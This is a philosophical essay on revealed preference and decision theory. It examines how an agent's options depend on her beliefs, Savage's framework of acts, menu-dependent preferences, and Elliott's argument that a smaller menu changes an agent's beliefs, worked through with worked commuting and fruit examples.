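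An agent doesn't decide by comparing the options she really has. Suppose she believes that her options are A and B, when they are really A and C, and that B and C both have a higher expected utility than A. We shouldn't predict that she will do C, since she doesn't know that she can, or that she will do B, since she can't. An account of rational choice therefore seems to need subjective options as well, which are descriptions of her acts that leave out whatever she is unsure of. Such an account has to say what she must believe for a proposition to be a subjective option.

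For a proposition to be one of an agent's options, Elliott requires at least that she give it a credence above 0, because nobody is disposed to choose something she considers impossible. Even this requirement makes her options depend on her beliefs. Two hikers with identical bodies at identical junctions would have different options if only one of them gave a credence of 0 to turning left, and an interpreter could not tell them apart just by listing the ways each could move.

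Richard Jeffrey proposed a stronger condition in 1968. A proposition is "actual" for an agent if she can perform an act whose direct effect will be to change her credence in it to 0 or 1. Ordinarily, the proposition that she blows her nose is actual for her. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel required instead that she be certain she can make the proposition true. An interpreter could not list options of either kind before knowing the agent's beliefs, because Sobel's depend on what she is certain of before she decides and Jeffrey's depend on what deciding would make her certain of.

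Sobel's and Jeffrey's conditions can give different results. Suppose the cups of water and petrol are unmarked and look alike. Ruth can be certain that one of the decisions open to her would result in her drinking water, so on Schwarz's reading of "can", drinking water satisfies Sobel's condition. But she couldn't become certain that she will drink water just by deciding to, so Jeffrey's condition correctly excludes drinking water from her options. Jeffrey's condition also excludes it in the original case, where she is wrong about which cup is which, unless she is entitled to be *absolutely* certain of the contents.

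But certainty is a demanding requirement. Whatever description of her act we choose, Ruth might have misleading evidence that it is false, and Schwarz asks whether it would be rational for her to bet her life on its being true. Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target raises a related problem. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of his joints. If each is an option, there must be thousands of propositions of which he could become certain, yet he would struggle to state even two. Schwarz holds that the direction in which he points the rifle is a voluntary choice, which we explain by his goals and his information. He therefore rejects the possible reply that the marksman only decides to aim at the target and some unconscious process does the rest.

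Several philosophers, including Sobel, have treated options as decisions, intentions or attempts rather than bodily acts, and there is a good argument for doing so. If raising her arms were one of Ruth's options, her wish not to be paralysed would count as a reason to raise them, because she cannot raise them if she is paralysed. That wish would not count as a reason to decide to raise them, because she could make that decision even if she were paralysed.

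Brian Hedden defended a version of this view in 2012. As Schwarz reports it, Hedden held that the decisions an agent can make do not depend on external facts that she may not know. He illustrated this with the view that she can decide to do something if and only if she does not believe that she would fail to do it if she decided to. This does not require her to be certain of success, or anything close to it, but an interpreter still could not list her options without knowing what she believes about her own success. Schwarz objects with the case of a demon who will strike the hiker down as soon as he detects that she is about to decide to turn left. She cannot make that decision, even if she is sure that she can. Hedden accepts this and holds that decision theory does not apply to such cases. Schwarz is inclined to agree that it does not apply, but concludes that the decisions available to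 an agent generally do depend on facts outside her mind. Hedden's view also does not help with the marksman, who decides to shoot at the target but not on a list of angles.

In Jeffrey's second account, an option is an assignment of probabilities to the things the agent might end up doing. Schwarz tests this on a robot that can send a command to move left. If the robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a slippery floor or a glass wall will stop it, its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is probably slippery, the same command might be a different option, with a probability of 0.5 for each outcome. The robot's beliefs are part of the option in this account, so we can't identify the option without knowing them. Schwarz objects that Jeffrey does not explain how the robot could work out which probabilities go with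 each command.

Schwarz's own theory begins with the commands. Whenever an agent decides, her beliefs and desires produce a control state, which causes her to move, shift her attention or form a plan. For each control state X, she assigns probabilities to a special item X*, and these items are her options. X* works like a bare label. It doesn't describe her muscles or nerves, and it is logically independent of every ordinary proposition about the world. Schwarz calls such options "virtual". By observing what happens after she chooses X*, she learns how probable it makes various results, such as a movement to the left. Choosing X* makes her certain of X*, but this certainty is harmless because it excludes no ordinary possibility, not even paralysis. The marksman can have thousands of these labels without being able to describe what any of them does.

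The virtual options account requires the agent to have fewer beliefs than any of the other accounts does. She need not believe anything in particular about her control states, although without some credences about their results she would have no basis for choosing between them. An interpreter who knew everything about her brain might find the control states before he knew what she believed. But he could not use them as items in a preference ranking, because Ruth chooses the state that normally makes her say "yes" when someone offers her cake and avoids it when someone offers her a saucer of mud, even though her desires are the same on both occasions.

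The interpreter could use Lewis's states to turn each virtual option into a function from states to outcomes, but he would face the same difficulty again. Whether the offer is cake or mud, saying "yes" would correspond to the same function, which assigns to each state the outcome it specifies for saying "yes". Ruth ranks this function high when the offer is cake and low when it is mud because her beliefs about which state is actual differ. To combine her choices from different occasions into a single ranking, the interpreter would need to know how her beliefs had changed between them.

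### Unknown menus and menus that depend on belief

The argument from belief raises an epistemic problem, because an onlooker cannot tell which options Ruth faced. It also raises a separate, constitutive problem, because her options depend in part on what she believes.

Elliott rejects the revealed preference thesis for reasons other than the epistemic problem. He assumes for the sake of argument that we can know an agent's options without knowing her beliefs. He is right to do so, because the thesis can be true even if nobody can identify an agent's menus, just as it can be true even though she will never face most of them.

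Ruth and Naomi are therefore not a counterexample to determination, although they make the same movement and rank apples and bananas differently. Ruth chose between a banana and a wax apple, and Naomi between a banana and an apple. If Ruth had Naomi's menu, which would involve her realising that the apple was real, she would take the apple. The two women thus have different choice dispositions, as determination requires of people with different preferences. Their case does refute the idea that an onlooker can read people's rankings directly from their movements, since he would conclude that both women rank bananas above apples.

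The constitutive problem is more serious because it affects what the thesis can mean. If the thesis is about objective options, an interpreter can list them without knowing the agent's current beliefs, but the thesis is then false, because Ruth took the banana when she could have taken a real apple, which she would have preferred. If the thesis is about subjective options, this counterexample disappears, but we can no longer specify the menu M in C(M) without mentioning her beliefs.

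This is usually manageable for economists, because they can tell the participants in an experiment what each option contains and can often assume that shoppers know what they are buying. Thoma seems right, for such cases, that the standard methods still work under a limited mentalism about options. A radical interpreter cannot make such assumptions. He also cannot start from a record of choices between subjective options, because that record already includes facts about belief.

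He can still try to work out everything at once by proposing a complete set of beliefs and values, deriving the agent's options and ranking from it, and checking whether her behaviour fits. This is no more circular than solving two equations for two unknowns. But he has to give up the two-stage method that relies on representation theorems. More than one set may also fit, since Ruth's beliefs and values and Naomi's would each explain why a woman reaches for the banana.

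If options depend on beliefs, it is also harder to vary the menu as the derivation requires. On Sobel's condition, singing a Springsteen song to the end is one of Ruth's options only if she is certain she can do it. Suppose she isn't certain tonight. Then in any situation where her menu consists of singing the song and cooking, she is more confident of her voice than she actually is tonight, and that extra confidence may affect how much she wants to sing (see "Why a change of options changes preferences").

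## Whether every pair of options could be offered

Condition 2 of the derivation is that for any two options, there is a possible situation in which Ruth could choose either of them and nothing else. It is easy to imagine such a situation for Thai and Italian food. But an interpreter who wants to apply a representation theorem also needs to know how Ruth ranks much stranger things, some of which she could never be offered.

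### Savage's acts

*Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott 2017) explains that most representation theorems use a framework Savage developed. Its acts are functions from states to consequences, like those for the apple that might be wax. Exactly one state is actual, and the consequences describe what the agent might end up with, in as much detail as she cares about. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act. Savage explained preference using option-counterfactual choices from pairs. Loosely, to prefer one act to another is to be disposed to decide on it if one had to choose between the two, "no other acts being available".

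Suppose Ruth is unsure only whether the Thai cook is working and whether it will rain tonight, which makes four states. Suppose also that she cares only about whether she gets a superb Thai meal, a poor Thai meal or an Italian dinner. Here are four acts:

| | Cook working, rain | Cook working, dry | Cook away, rain | Cook away, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the Thai place | superb | superb | poor | poor |
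| Going to the Italian place | Italian | Italian | Italian | Italian |
| A bet on rain | superb | poor | superb | poor |
| A guaranteed superb meal | superb | superb | superb | superb |

An act assigns one of the three consequences to each of the four states, so there are 3⁴ = 81 acts and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs of acts. Savage's axioms require Ruth to rank all 81, although she can only choose between the two restaurants tonight. His full theorem also assumes infinitely many states, and therefore infinitely many acts, because preferences over only 81 acts would determine her credences only roughly.

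The theorem relies on acts that nobody has offered Ruth because these acts separate what she believes from what she values. Going to the Thai place amounts to a bet on the cook. If Ruth prefers it to the bet on rain, and prefers superb meals to poor ones, she must think it more likely that the cook is working than that it will rain. We compare constant acts to find out how she ranks the meals. The expected utility of a constant act is the utility of its consequence, whatever her credences are, so she ranks the three meals as she ranks the three constant acts.

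### Unavailable and impossible acts

Critics of Savage's theorem have long objected to constant acts. Ruth can get an Italian dinner in every state, but she can't guarantee herself a superb Thai meal tonight. In his later paper, Elliott replies that Savage probably didn't mean that all these acts were available. If they were, as James Joyce pointed out, any minimally rational agent would choose the constant act with the best consequence, and the theorem would apply only to omnipotent beings.

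The revealed preference thesis covers every possible menu, so it also covers acts that are unavailable but could have been offered. The Thai restaurant could have hired a second cook as good as the first, and Ruth could then have faced a choice between a guaranteed superb meal and the bet on rain. Nothing she could do at the table with the fruit corresponds to the apple/banana function, but a host could have promised her the apple if it was real and a banana if it was wax.

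Other acts are impossible. Suppose Ruth is fond of the regular cook, and one of her consequences is eating a superb meal that he cooked tonight. Nothing she does could have this consequence in a state where he is away all night. So nobody could perform the constant act that assigns it to every state, although that act is well defined as a function.

Option-counterfactuals give no useful information about impossible acts. In the standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a conditional with an impossible antecedent is true whatever its consequent. It would then be true both that Ruth would be disposed to choose the impossible act over Italian food and that she would be disposed to choose Italian food over the impossible act, so the two would tie in her counterfactual choice ranking. The impossible act would tie with Thai food for the same reason, so if the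 ranking were transitive, Thai and Italian food would tie as well. Some philosophers reject this treatment of impossible antecedents, but they would still have to explain what makes it true that she would choose one option over the other.

### How finely the agent's values divide the world

Whether an act is impossible depends on how we describe the consequences, and that depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose that, besides her meal, Ruth cares about her garden, which needs rain, and feels sorry for the cook, who misses work only when his back is bad. Each of the three meals now comes in four versions, one for each state, so there are 12 consequences and 12⁴ = 20,736 functions from states to consequences. Each consequence can occur in only one state. For example, a superb meal on a wet night with the cook away can't occur on a dry night. Only 81 of the functions assign every state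 a consequence that could occur in it, and none of these is constant. Pairs of these functions make up about one in 66,000 of the pairs that Savage's axioms require her to rank.

Elliott argues that the more finely an agent's values divide the possible worlds, the less likely it is that every function from states to consequences corresponds to a possible act. If an agent assigns a different value to every possible world, there is almost certainly at least one world in which every act she performs is one she also performs in some other world. No act could then guarantee her an outcome exactly as good as that world, so the corresponding constant act is impossible however we divide up the states. If an agent distinguishes only two or three consequences, there is very plausibly some way of dividing up the states so that each consequence has a possible act that would guarantee it. Most people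 care about a great many things, so Savage's assumption is a problem for them, although his axioms don't require such fine distinctions.

Later theorems assume less. Elliott cites two that follow the structure of Savage's, by Mohammed Abdellaoui and Peter Wakker (2005) and by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu (2018). If Gaifman and Liu restrict themselves to acts with finitely many consequences, they need only two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally, rather than a constant act for every consequence. The Ruth who cares only about her dinner easily satisfies this much weaker assumption, but the Ruth who also cares about the cook and the garden does not, because no constant act is possible for her. A similar problem will arise for any theorem that measures credences by comparing bets with the same prize, since none of her 12 consequences could be the prize in two different states.

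How much this damages the claim that choice dispositions determine preferences depends on whether people have preferences between impossible acts. If Ruth does, someone else could share all her choice dispositions and still rank those acts differently. But she probably has no such preferences, since it is hard to see what they would consist in. In that case, her choices could still determine how she ranks possible acts. But the interpreter would lack the complete ranking that Savage's theorem requires, so he could not use the theorem to work out her credences and utilities.

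Jeffrey's decision theory avoids constant acts because agents rank propositions instead of functions. However, most pairs of propositions cannot form a menu either. In Elliott's model, the options on a menu are mutually exclusive, so Ruth could never have to choose between eating Thai food and eating either Thai or Italian food. Four ways her evening could go form 15 propositions (leaving out the impossible one) and 105 pairs, of which only 25 are mutually exclusive. The interpreter can use the theory to fill some of the gaps. If Ruth prefers Thai food to Italian, for instance, the proposition that she eats one or the other must come between them, because its value is a weighted average of theirs. But if cooking is her favourite, whether she ranks "Thai or cooking" above "Italian or cooking" depends on her credences, which the interpreter was hoping to infer from her ranking.

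### When the menu is part of the outcome

Condition 2 can fail even for ordinary pieces of fruit. An apple that Ruth takes may also be the thing on the left, and taking it may leave a banana for somebody else. Schwarz points out that Ruth might care about any such detail, even that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris and the alternative is a banana. If we don't want to prejudge what she cares about, it seems we have to include all these details in the description of her option. But then, Schwarz argues, the revealed preference method breaks down completely, because no option ever appears in two choice situations.

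A small example shows how much information is lost. Apples, bananas and oranges form seven menus, and each fruit is on four of them. If we include the menu in each option's description, there are 12 options instead of three. They form 66 pairs, but only three of those pairs could be offered as a whole menu. One of the three consists of an apple when the only alternative is a banana, and a banana when the only alternative is an apple. Ruth's choice between apples and bananas then has no option in common with her choice between bananas and oranges, so we can't use transitivity to connect them. Whatever she chooses from the three two-fruit menus, 90 strict rankings of their six options fit her choices. If each fruit were the same option on every menu, these choices would leave only one ranking of the fruits, or none if they formed a cycle.

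In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List show that redescribing the options in this way also makes the theory of preference impossible to refute by observing choices. If we replace each option with a pair consisting of the option and its menu, some preference relation over these pairs will account for any choice function, however erratic, because each pair occurs on exactly one menu. The hypothesis that an agent chooses according to a preference ranking can therefore be tested only together with an assumption about what the options are.

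Some people care about what else is on the menu, so we can't always leave the menu out of an option's description. Erna, the polite guest who won't take the last fruit in the basket, takes the apple when there is also an orange but takes nothing when there is only the apple. Her choices violate Sen's contraction condition only if "taking the apple" is the same option in both cases. They satisfy it if we describe her as ranking taking a fruit and leaving another first, taking nothing second and taking the last fruit third.

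The two ways of taking a fruit can never be on the same menu, because no basket contains exactly one fruit and also more than one. We can still infer that Erna prefers taking a fruit and leaving one to taking the last fruit, because she would rather do the first than take nothing, and would rather take nothing than take the last fruit. This inference holds only if taking nothing is the same option for her whichever basket she is offered.

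Suppose Erna is hungry enough to take the apple from either basket, though she would still rather eat it with an orange left behind. Her brother Otto would also take the apple from either basket, but he doesn't mind whether an orange is left. Because they would make the same choices, those choices do not reveal this difference in their preferences.

Their earlier choices might reveal it. If Erna came across the basket before dinner, she might add an orange to it, which Otto wouldn't bother to do. She would in effect be choosing between eating the last apple and eating an apple with an orange left over. But this earlier choice only helps if she doesn't care about having had it. If she particularly dislikes taking the last apple when she could have prevented it from being the last, the opportunity to add an orange changes the outcomes she is comparing.

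An agent who cared in this way about every alternative she had ever had could have different preferences from someone else but the same choice dispositions, which would make her a counterexample to determination. Polite people don't usually care about every past alternative, though, and for Erna a suitable earlier choice would probably be enough.

### Which differences should count

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. An apple is then the same option on every menu, regardless of who gets the banana. Schwarz objects that real people also care about other things, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent their values. This may matter little when forecasting how many apples a shop will sell. But the assumption doesn't help someone who wants to know what Erna prefers, because her choices don't fit any ranking of apples, oranges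 and nothing.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a less drastic restriction in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of several is not, so these are different outcomes for Erna. The day of the week presumably gives nobody a reason to prefer an apple, so an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are the same outcome. Most options can then appear on many menus, and some patterns of choice still count as irrational.

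Broome's principle is difficult for an interpreter to use because it depends on what an agent could rationally care about. Suppose Ruth prefers apples to bananas on Mondays and bananas to apples on every other day, for no reason. The principle treats all her apples alike, so she would seem to keep changing her mind, although her preferences about Monday apples never change. The interpreter would also have to decide which preferences are rational before he could infer any preferences from her choices. This would require a substantial assumption about value that he could not derive from the choices themselves.

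Dietrich and List try to represent what the agent cares about. They distinguish the options as an observer describes them, such as pieces of fruit, from the options as the agent perceives them, which are bundles of properties. They explain her choices with a function that specifies which properties matter to her in each context and a ranking of these bundles that is the same in all contexts. She chooses the option whose bundle she ranks highest.

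One of their examples, Polite Pauline, cares about the size of a fruit and whether taking it would be polite. Taking a fruit is impolite if it is the last of its kind. She ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because the banana is the last one. A fruit can be big, medium or small, and taking it can be polite or impolite, so there are six possible bundles of these features. They form 15 pairs, and for each pair, some basket of apples and bananas offers only those two bundles. So condition 2 is met in terms of Pauline's own values, even though her choices depend on what else is in the basket.

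This works because one fruit in a basket can be a polite choice when another isn't. Other properties, such as whether any chocolate-covered fruit is on offer, belong to the whole menu. If an agent ranked eating an apple when chocolate-covered fruit was on offer above eating one when it wasn't, no single menu could offer her both options. Erna's rule about the last fruit in the basket causes the same difficulty, because it can never distinguish between two fruits in the same basket.

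Dietrich and List also describe Weak-willed William, who ranks bundles as Pauline does but forgets his manners when he smells chocolate. He takes the small apple in her example, but if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, he takes the big banana. His ranking of properties stays the same, but politeness stops mattering to him, so his ranking of the fruits depends on the menu.

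The main drawback of the approach is that somebody has to decide beforehand which properties might matter. Dietrich and List call this an auxiliary hypothesis and compare it to the background assumptions that scientists need to test any theory. If the list of properties includes a separate one for every combination of option and menu, any choice function can be explained, but the explanation is empty. For example, the agent chose the apple from this basket because she preferred the apple from this basket.

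Even with a sensible list of properties, several explanations may fit the same choices. Suppose someone always chooses the option most similar to an ideal that varies with the context. He might always care about closeness to the ideal, whatever it is, or he might care about closeness to one particular thing in one context and to another thing in the next. Dietrich and List suggest preferring simpler explanations or looking at other evidence, such as what people say about their choices and how their brains respond. These suggestions are reasonable, but relying on them means accepting that choices do not always determine the preferences over properties that explain them.

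Another approach is to enlarge the outcomes deliberately. Koch and colleagues study counterfactual utilities, which depend both on what happens and on what would have happened under each alternative. In one of their examples, three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. Lottery a pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery b pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery c pays 3, 5 or 7. The draws are independent, and the agent chooses between two lotteries at a time, caring only about getting more than the other would have paid. Of the nine possible pairs of prizes in each choice, a beats b in five, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five. She therefore chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, which is a cycle.

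The cycle disappears if each outcome includes the alternative as well as the option chosen. Choosing a when b was the alternative is then a different outcome from choosing a when c was. She is indifferent between the three winning choices and prefers each of them to each of the three losing ones, which is transitive. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over probability distributions on these enlarged outcomes satisfy the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern if and only if they maximise the expectation of some counterfactual utility. That utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

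This answers the charge that agents who care about alternatives are incoherent, but it makes condition 2 harder to satisfy. To get a unique utility, Koch and colleagues require the agent to rank every combination of a policy and a population, where populations differ in how their members would respond to each treatment. Some comparisons between populations are realistic, as when a government can afford to introduce a programme in only one of two cities. But the agent must also rank what they call oracle policies, such as giving a new drug to exactly those patients who would live with it and die without it. No real doctor can do this, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody observes what would have happened under the other.

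The agent could instead rank only policies for a single population, but then her preferences don't determine a unique utility. Even if we know the makeup of the population, we can raise or lower the utility of every decision about a particular kind of patient by the same amount without changing her ranking of policies. So we can't tell whether she would rather treat a patient whom the drug would save or one who would have survived anyway. Koch and colleagues also consider regarding each kind of patient as a state in Savage's sense. There are then no constant acts, because every outcome includes the state in which it occurs. Ruth had none for the same reason when she cared about the cook and the garden.

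An oracle policy is arguably possible but unavailable, since a doctor who somehow knew how each patient would respond could carry it out. We could therefore ask what a real doctor would choose if her only options were two such policies. But she would have to know things that no doctor has ever been able to find out, and we might learn little from her preferences in that situation about the ones she has now (see "Why a change of options changes preferences").

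## Why a change of options changes preferences

Condition 3 of the derivation is that Ruth's preferences would be the same if she had only two of her options to choose from. Without it, her choice between the two would show only how she would rank them in some other situation. Elliott thinks this is where the revealed preference thesis fails. He argues that the thesis would conflict with any plausible theory of how people revise their beliefs, even if we could always identify an agent's options and she were never indifferent between any of them. Hausman had already made a similar argument in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. According to Elliott, defenders of revealed preference have neglected that argument and answered only the argument from belief.

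### From a hundred options to two

The agent in Elliott's example has a hundred options, which he ranks without ties from o₁ down to o₁₀₀. He chooses o₁. To find out how he ranks o₈₃ and o₈₄, we ask what he would choose if they were his only options. The thesis implies that he would choose o₈₃.

Elliott's modest principle covers only the preferences the agent would have with that menu, so we need to know whether he has the same preferences now. In Elliott's model, beliefs and values together determine preferences, and preferences determine choices. With only two options the agent no longer chooses o₁, so his beliefs or values must differ. Elliott assumes that the agent's values never change, which means the difference must lie in his beliefs. Lewis called the assumption of fixed values a "dire" over-simplification, but here it favours the thesis, since a person who lost 98 options at once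 might well come to value different things.

If his beliefs were unchanged, he would have the same reasons for choosing o₁ as he has now. To explain why he chose o₈₃ instead, we would have to suppose that he could detect his options by some "magical" means that guided his behaviour without affecting his beliefs. More plausibly, he has learned that the other options are gone.

The other beliefs the person would form then matter too. Elliott expects large changes, because a world in which someone has exactly two options would be very different from ours. For Ruth's only options to be cooking and reading a book, something would have to prevent her from going out, going to bed, phoning a friend or doing anything else. A gunman who ordered her to cook or read would not be enough, since she could still sing, though he might shoot her. He would also change her beliefs about what would happen if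 she cooked.

Suppose we know only that the agent's values are fixed and that he prefers o₈₃ to o₈₄. Elliott argues that we can be certain the agent would choose o₈₃ from the pair only if we can be certain that his new credences would be his old ones conditionalised on the proposition that he does one or the other. But the agent would learn something stronger, that these are the only things he *can* do. Someone can be sure that he will do one of two things while believing that he could have done any of a hundred. To believe that the other 98 are impossible, he needs "a major rethink of the causal structure of the world".

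Elliott accepts that the thesis is plausible for minor restrictions, which don't change the agent's beliefs much. But an interpreter who wants the whole ranking also needs menus without any of the agent's 82 favourite options, and the thesis is least plausible for those menus.

### A commute

A made-up example shows how a smaller menu can reverse a preference. Ruth can drive to work, cycle or take the metro. Driving is worth 8 to her and the metro 4, whatever the weather, while cycling is worth 10 in fine weather and 0 in a storm. The city sometimes closes the roads to cars, usually because of a storm, but leaves the cycle path open. When Ruth wakes up, her credences are:

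| | Fine weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Roads open | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Roads closed | 0.01 | 0.04 |

She hears on the radio that the roads are open. Her credence in fine weather becomes 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6, so cycling has an expected utility of 6. She ranks driving first, cycling second and the metro third, and she drives.

If cycling and the metro were Ruth's only options, it would be because the roads had closed. She would have heard this on the radio, so her credence in fine weather would be 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Cycling would then be worth 2, and she would take the metro. So Ruth prefers cycling to the metro, but she would choose the metro if she had to choose between them.

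The other four conditions hold. Her options are clear, the pair could be her menu, she would choose what she then most preferred, and her ranking has no ties or gaps. Her values are also the same in both situations, since a ride in fine weather is worth 10 to her in each, and only her evidence differs.

Sen's conditions would not reveal that anything was wrong. Suppose that if the metro were unavailable, it would be because of a strike, and if she couldn't cycle, it would be because of a puncture. Neither a strike nor a puncture would be evidence about the weather.

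| Menu | Credence in fine weather | Driving | Cycling | Metro | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | Driving |
| Driving or cycling | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | | Driving |
| Driving or metro | 0.6 | 8 | | 4 | Driving |
| Cycling or metro | 0.2 | | 2 | 4 | Metro |

These choices satisfy both α and β. They give her a complete and transitive counterfactual choice ranking, with driving first, the metro second and cycling third. But she actually prefers cycling to the metro.

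Now suppose Naomi has the same values as Ruth and would also have a credence of 0.2 in fine weather if the roads were closed. But she thinks fine weather is less likely than Ruth does when the roads are open, and her credence in fine weather this morning is 0.3. Cycling is worth only 3 to her, so she ranks it below the metro. Both women would drive if the roads were open, and both would take the metro if the roads were closed, since they would then agree about the weather. They would make the same choice from every menu in the table, although Ruth prefers cycling to the metro and Naomi has the opposite preference.

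A critic of determination needs a case like this, but it isn't yet a complete refutation, because the interpreter can add options. Suppose he offered each woman, as an alternative to going to work, a bet worth 20 in fine weather and nothing in a storm. With the roads open, the bet would be worth 12 to Ruth, who would take it, and 6 to Naomi, who would drive. If the offer didn't affect their beliefs about the weather, their choices would show that their credences differed. But it could affect them, since someone who offers a generous bet on fine weather may know something about the forecast. The interpreter would also have inferred how the women rank cycling and the metro from a theory of their beliefs and values, not from what they would choose between the two. The revealed preference thesis is false in this example whether or not this method works.

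Gaining an option can also change beliefs. For example, Ruth becomes certain that she can sing a Springsteen song to the end, so she expects to sing it better.

### Evidence that preserves the ranking

In Jeffrey's decision theory, one kind of evidence is guaranteed to leave Ruth's ranking of cycling and the metro as it is. The value of an option o is the same weighted average as in Elliott's model:

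value(o) = Σ B(w | o) V(w).

Here B(w | o) is her credence in world w conditional on o, and V(w) is the value she gives to w. Suppose she learns exactly the proposition p, that she cycles or takes the metro. Both options entail p, so "o and p" is the same proposition as o. After she conditionalises on p, her new credence in w conditional on o is therefore

B(w and o and p) / B(o and p) = B(w and o) / B(o) = B(w | o),

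which is what it was before. Cycling is still worth 6 and the metro 4.

Elliott's claim that only conditionalising on p would give us certainty is slightly too strong. Any change of belief that leaves Ruth's credences conditional on each of the two options unchanged will preserve her ranking, even if she becomes almost sure which of them she will choose. Small changes in those conditional credences may also preserve it. Ruth prefers cycling as long as her credence in fine weather is above 0.4, so a slightly worse forecast wouldn't change her mind. This is why the thesis seems so natural in everyday cases, such as when the Thai restaurant closes because of a burst pipe and Ruth learns next to nothing about Italian food.

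But p is an unusual thing to learn. As Elliott points out, a full description of someone's sensory evidence includes everything she sees and hears, in order. Ruth might hear an announcement and see a grey sky. Any description of such sights and sounds rules out some ways of cycling and some ways of taking the metro while leaving others open, so it isn't equivalent to "I cycle or take the metro". Her choice then reveals how she ranks cycling after such an announcement against taking the metro after it, which may differ from how she ranks cycling and the metro now. The section "What choices under different evidence can determine" discusses whether such choices could be useful in some other way.

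Ruth would come closest to learning p if she resolved not to drive and knew that she always kept her resolutions. In the ordinary sense she could still drive, so her menu would be the same. But on Elliott's minimal condition, an option must have a credence above 0, so driving would no longer be an option if she were certain that she wouldn't drive. A defender of the thesis could therefore try to consider only menus that shrink because of resolutions. But people usually have a reason for giving up what they like best, such as a doctor's advice, and that reason may affect how they rank the alternatives.

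Causal decision theory, which Lewis defended in a 1981 paper, requires something different. It weights the outcomes of an act by the agent's credences in the states of the world, and these credences are *not* conditional on the act. The value of cycling therefore depends on Ruth's overall credence in fine weather. Suppose she suspects that a dark sky influences her more than she notices, so that her taking the metro would be a sign of a storm. Before she decides, with the roads open, her credences are:

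| | Fine weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| She drives | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| She cycles | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| She takes the metro | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Her overall credence in fine weather is 0.6, and so is her credence in fine weather conditional on cycling. Cycling is therefore worth 6 in both theories. Suppose she learns only that she cycles or takes the metro. Her overall credence in fine weather falls to 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. In Jeffrey's theory she still prefers cycling, because her credence in fine weather conditional on cycling is still 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. In causal decision theory cycling is now worth 3, so she prefers the metro.

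So a causal decision theorist cannot rely on p to preserve the ranking. The ranking would be preserved if Ruth's evidence left her credences about the states unchanged, but a smaller menu makes this difficult. In Lewis's theory, states specify what each of her acts would lead to. When she learns that the roads are closed, she has to rule out every state in which setting off by car would get her to work. The rethinking of causal structure that Elliott describes therefore affects the credences her ranking depends on.

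### Keeping other beliefs fixed

Defenders of the thesis might reply that we should instead ask what Ruth would choose if cycling and the metro were her only options and her other beliefs were unchanged. If her credence in fine weather were still 0.6, she would cycle, as her preference implies.

But her other beliefs can't all stay the same. This morning her credence in fine weather is 0.6, and she regards road closures as a sign of storms. If she becomes certain that the roads are closed, she must either lower that credence or stop regarding closures as a sign of storms. The defender needs her credence to stay at 0.6. If his reason is that her choice will then match her preference, he is using the preference to pick out the hypothetical case that was supposed to reveal it.

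Jeffrey's theory provides a rule that doesn't mention preference, which is to hold fixed the agent's credences conditional on each remaining option. Her choice is then guaranteed to match her preference, provided her values stay the same and she chooses what she most prefers. But the rule requires facts about her beliefs. This defeats the purpose for a radical interpreter, who hoped to infer her beliefs later, from her preferences. It also weakens the claim that choice dispositions determine preferences, since which dispositions count would now depend partly on her beliefs.

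We could instead change why Ruth loses an option. Suppose a friend tosses a coin to decide whether to borrow her car. If the friend takes it, Ruth learns nothing about the weather, and she cycles. An experimenter can do something similar by drawing each participant's menu at random and telling them so. Economists then need to assume only that the participants believe them. Random removal does not work for large restrictions. A coin toss couldn't leave Ruth with only her 83rd and 84th options unless it was connected to something powerful enough to remove the other 98, and discovering that such a thing existed would surely change her beliefs.

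A related objection is that the commuting example depends on a dubious reading of the counterfactual. It reasons from an event back to its cause by assuming that if Ruth couldn't drive, it would be because the roads had closed. Lewis held that we ordinarily evaluate a counterfactual instead by keeping the past as it was until shortly before the event and imagining a small miracle that brings the event about. On this reading, Ruth would hear that the roads were open and then find that her car had vanished. She would probably suspect a thief, keep her credence of 0.6 in fine weather, and cycle.

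This rescues the thesis in the commuting example, unless the thought of thieves makes Ruth reluctant to leave a bicycle outside her office. It helps much less when an agent has to lose dozens of options at once. However we imagine the options disappearing, the agent has to notice that they are gone to choose from what remains, and he will form some opinion about what happened to them.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare outcomes that include everything Ruth cares about. She ranks cycling in fine weather above driving, driving above the metro, and the metro above cycling in a storm. No forecast will change this ranking, because the descriptions already include everything that matters to her. Condition 3 therefore holds for such outcomes, as long as her values don't change. But condition 2 is now a problem, because Ruth can choose to cycle but can't choose to cycle in fine weather.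 If somebody gave her that power, she would have to know about it to use it. The same is true of the doctor with oracle policies, whose extra knowledge would also change how she ranked ordinary treatments.

### Menus that shrink without the agent's knowledge

The loss of an option can't change Ruth's beliefs if she doesn't find out about it. Suppose the roads are closed but her radio is broken. Her credence in fine weather is still 0.6, as the defender of the thesis wants, but she also still believes that she can drive, and she still prefers driving. She gets into her car and learns of the closure when she reaches the first barrier. She therefore never chooses between cycling and the metro while her old beliefs are intact. On accounts that make options depend on what the agent believes she can do, driving remains one of her options until she learns of the closure.

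In a better version of this reply, she forgets about the car and so chooses between cycling and the metro without having received any news. Even if she also forgot what she had heard on the radio and went back to the credences she had on waking, her credence in fine weather would be 0.58 and she would cycle. It is plausible that she would forget about the car, since people overlook most of their options most of the time.

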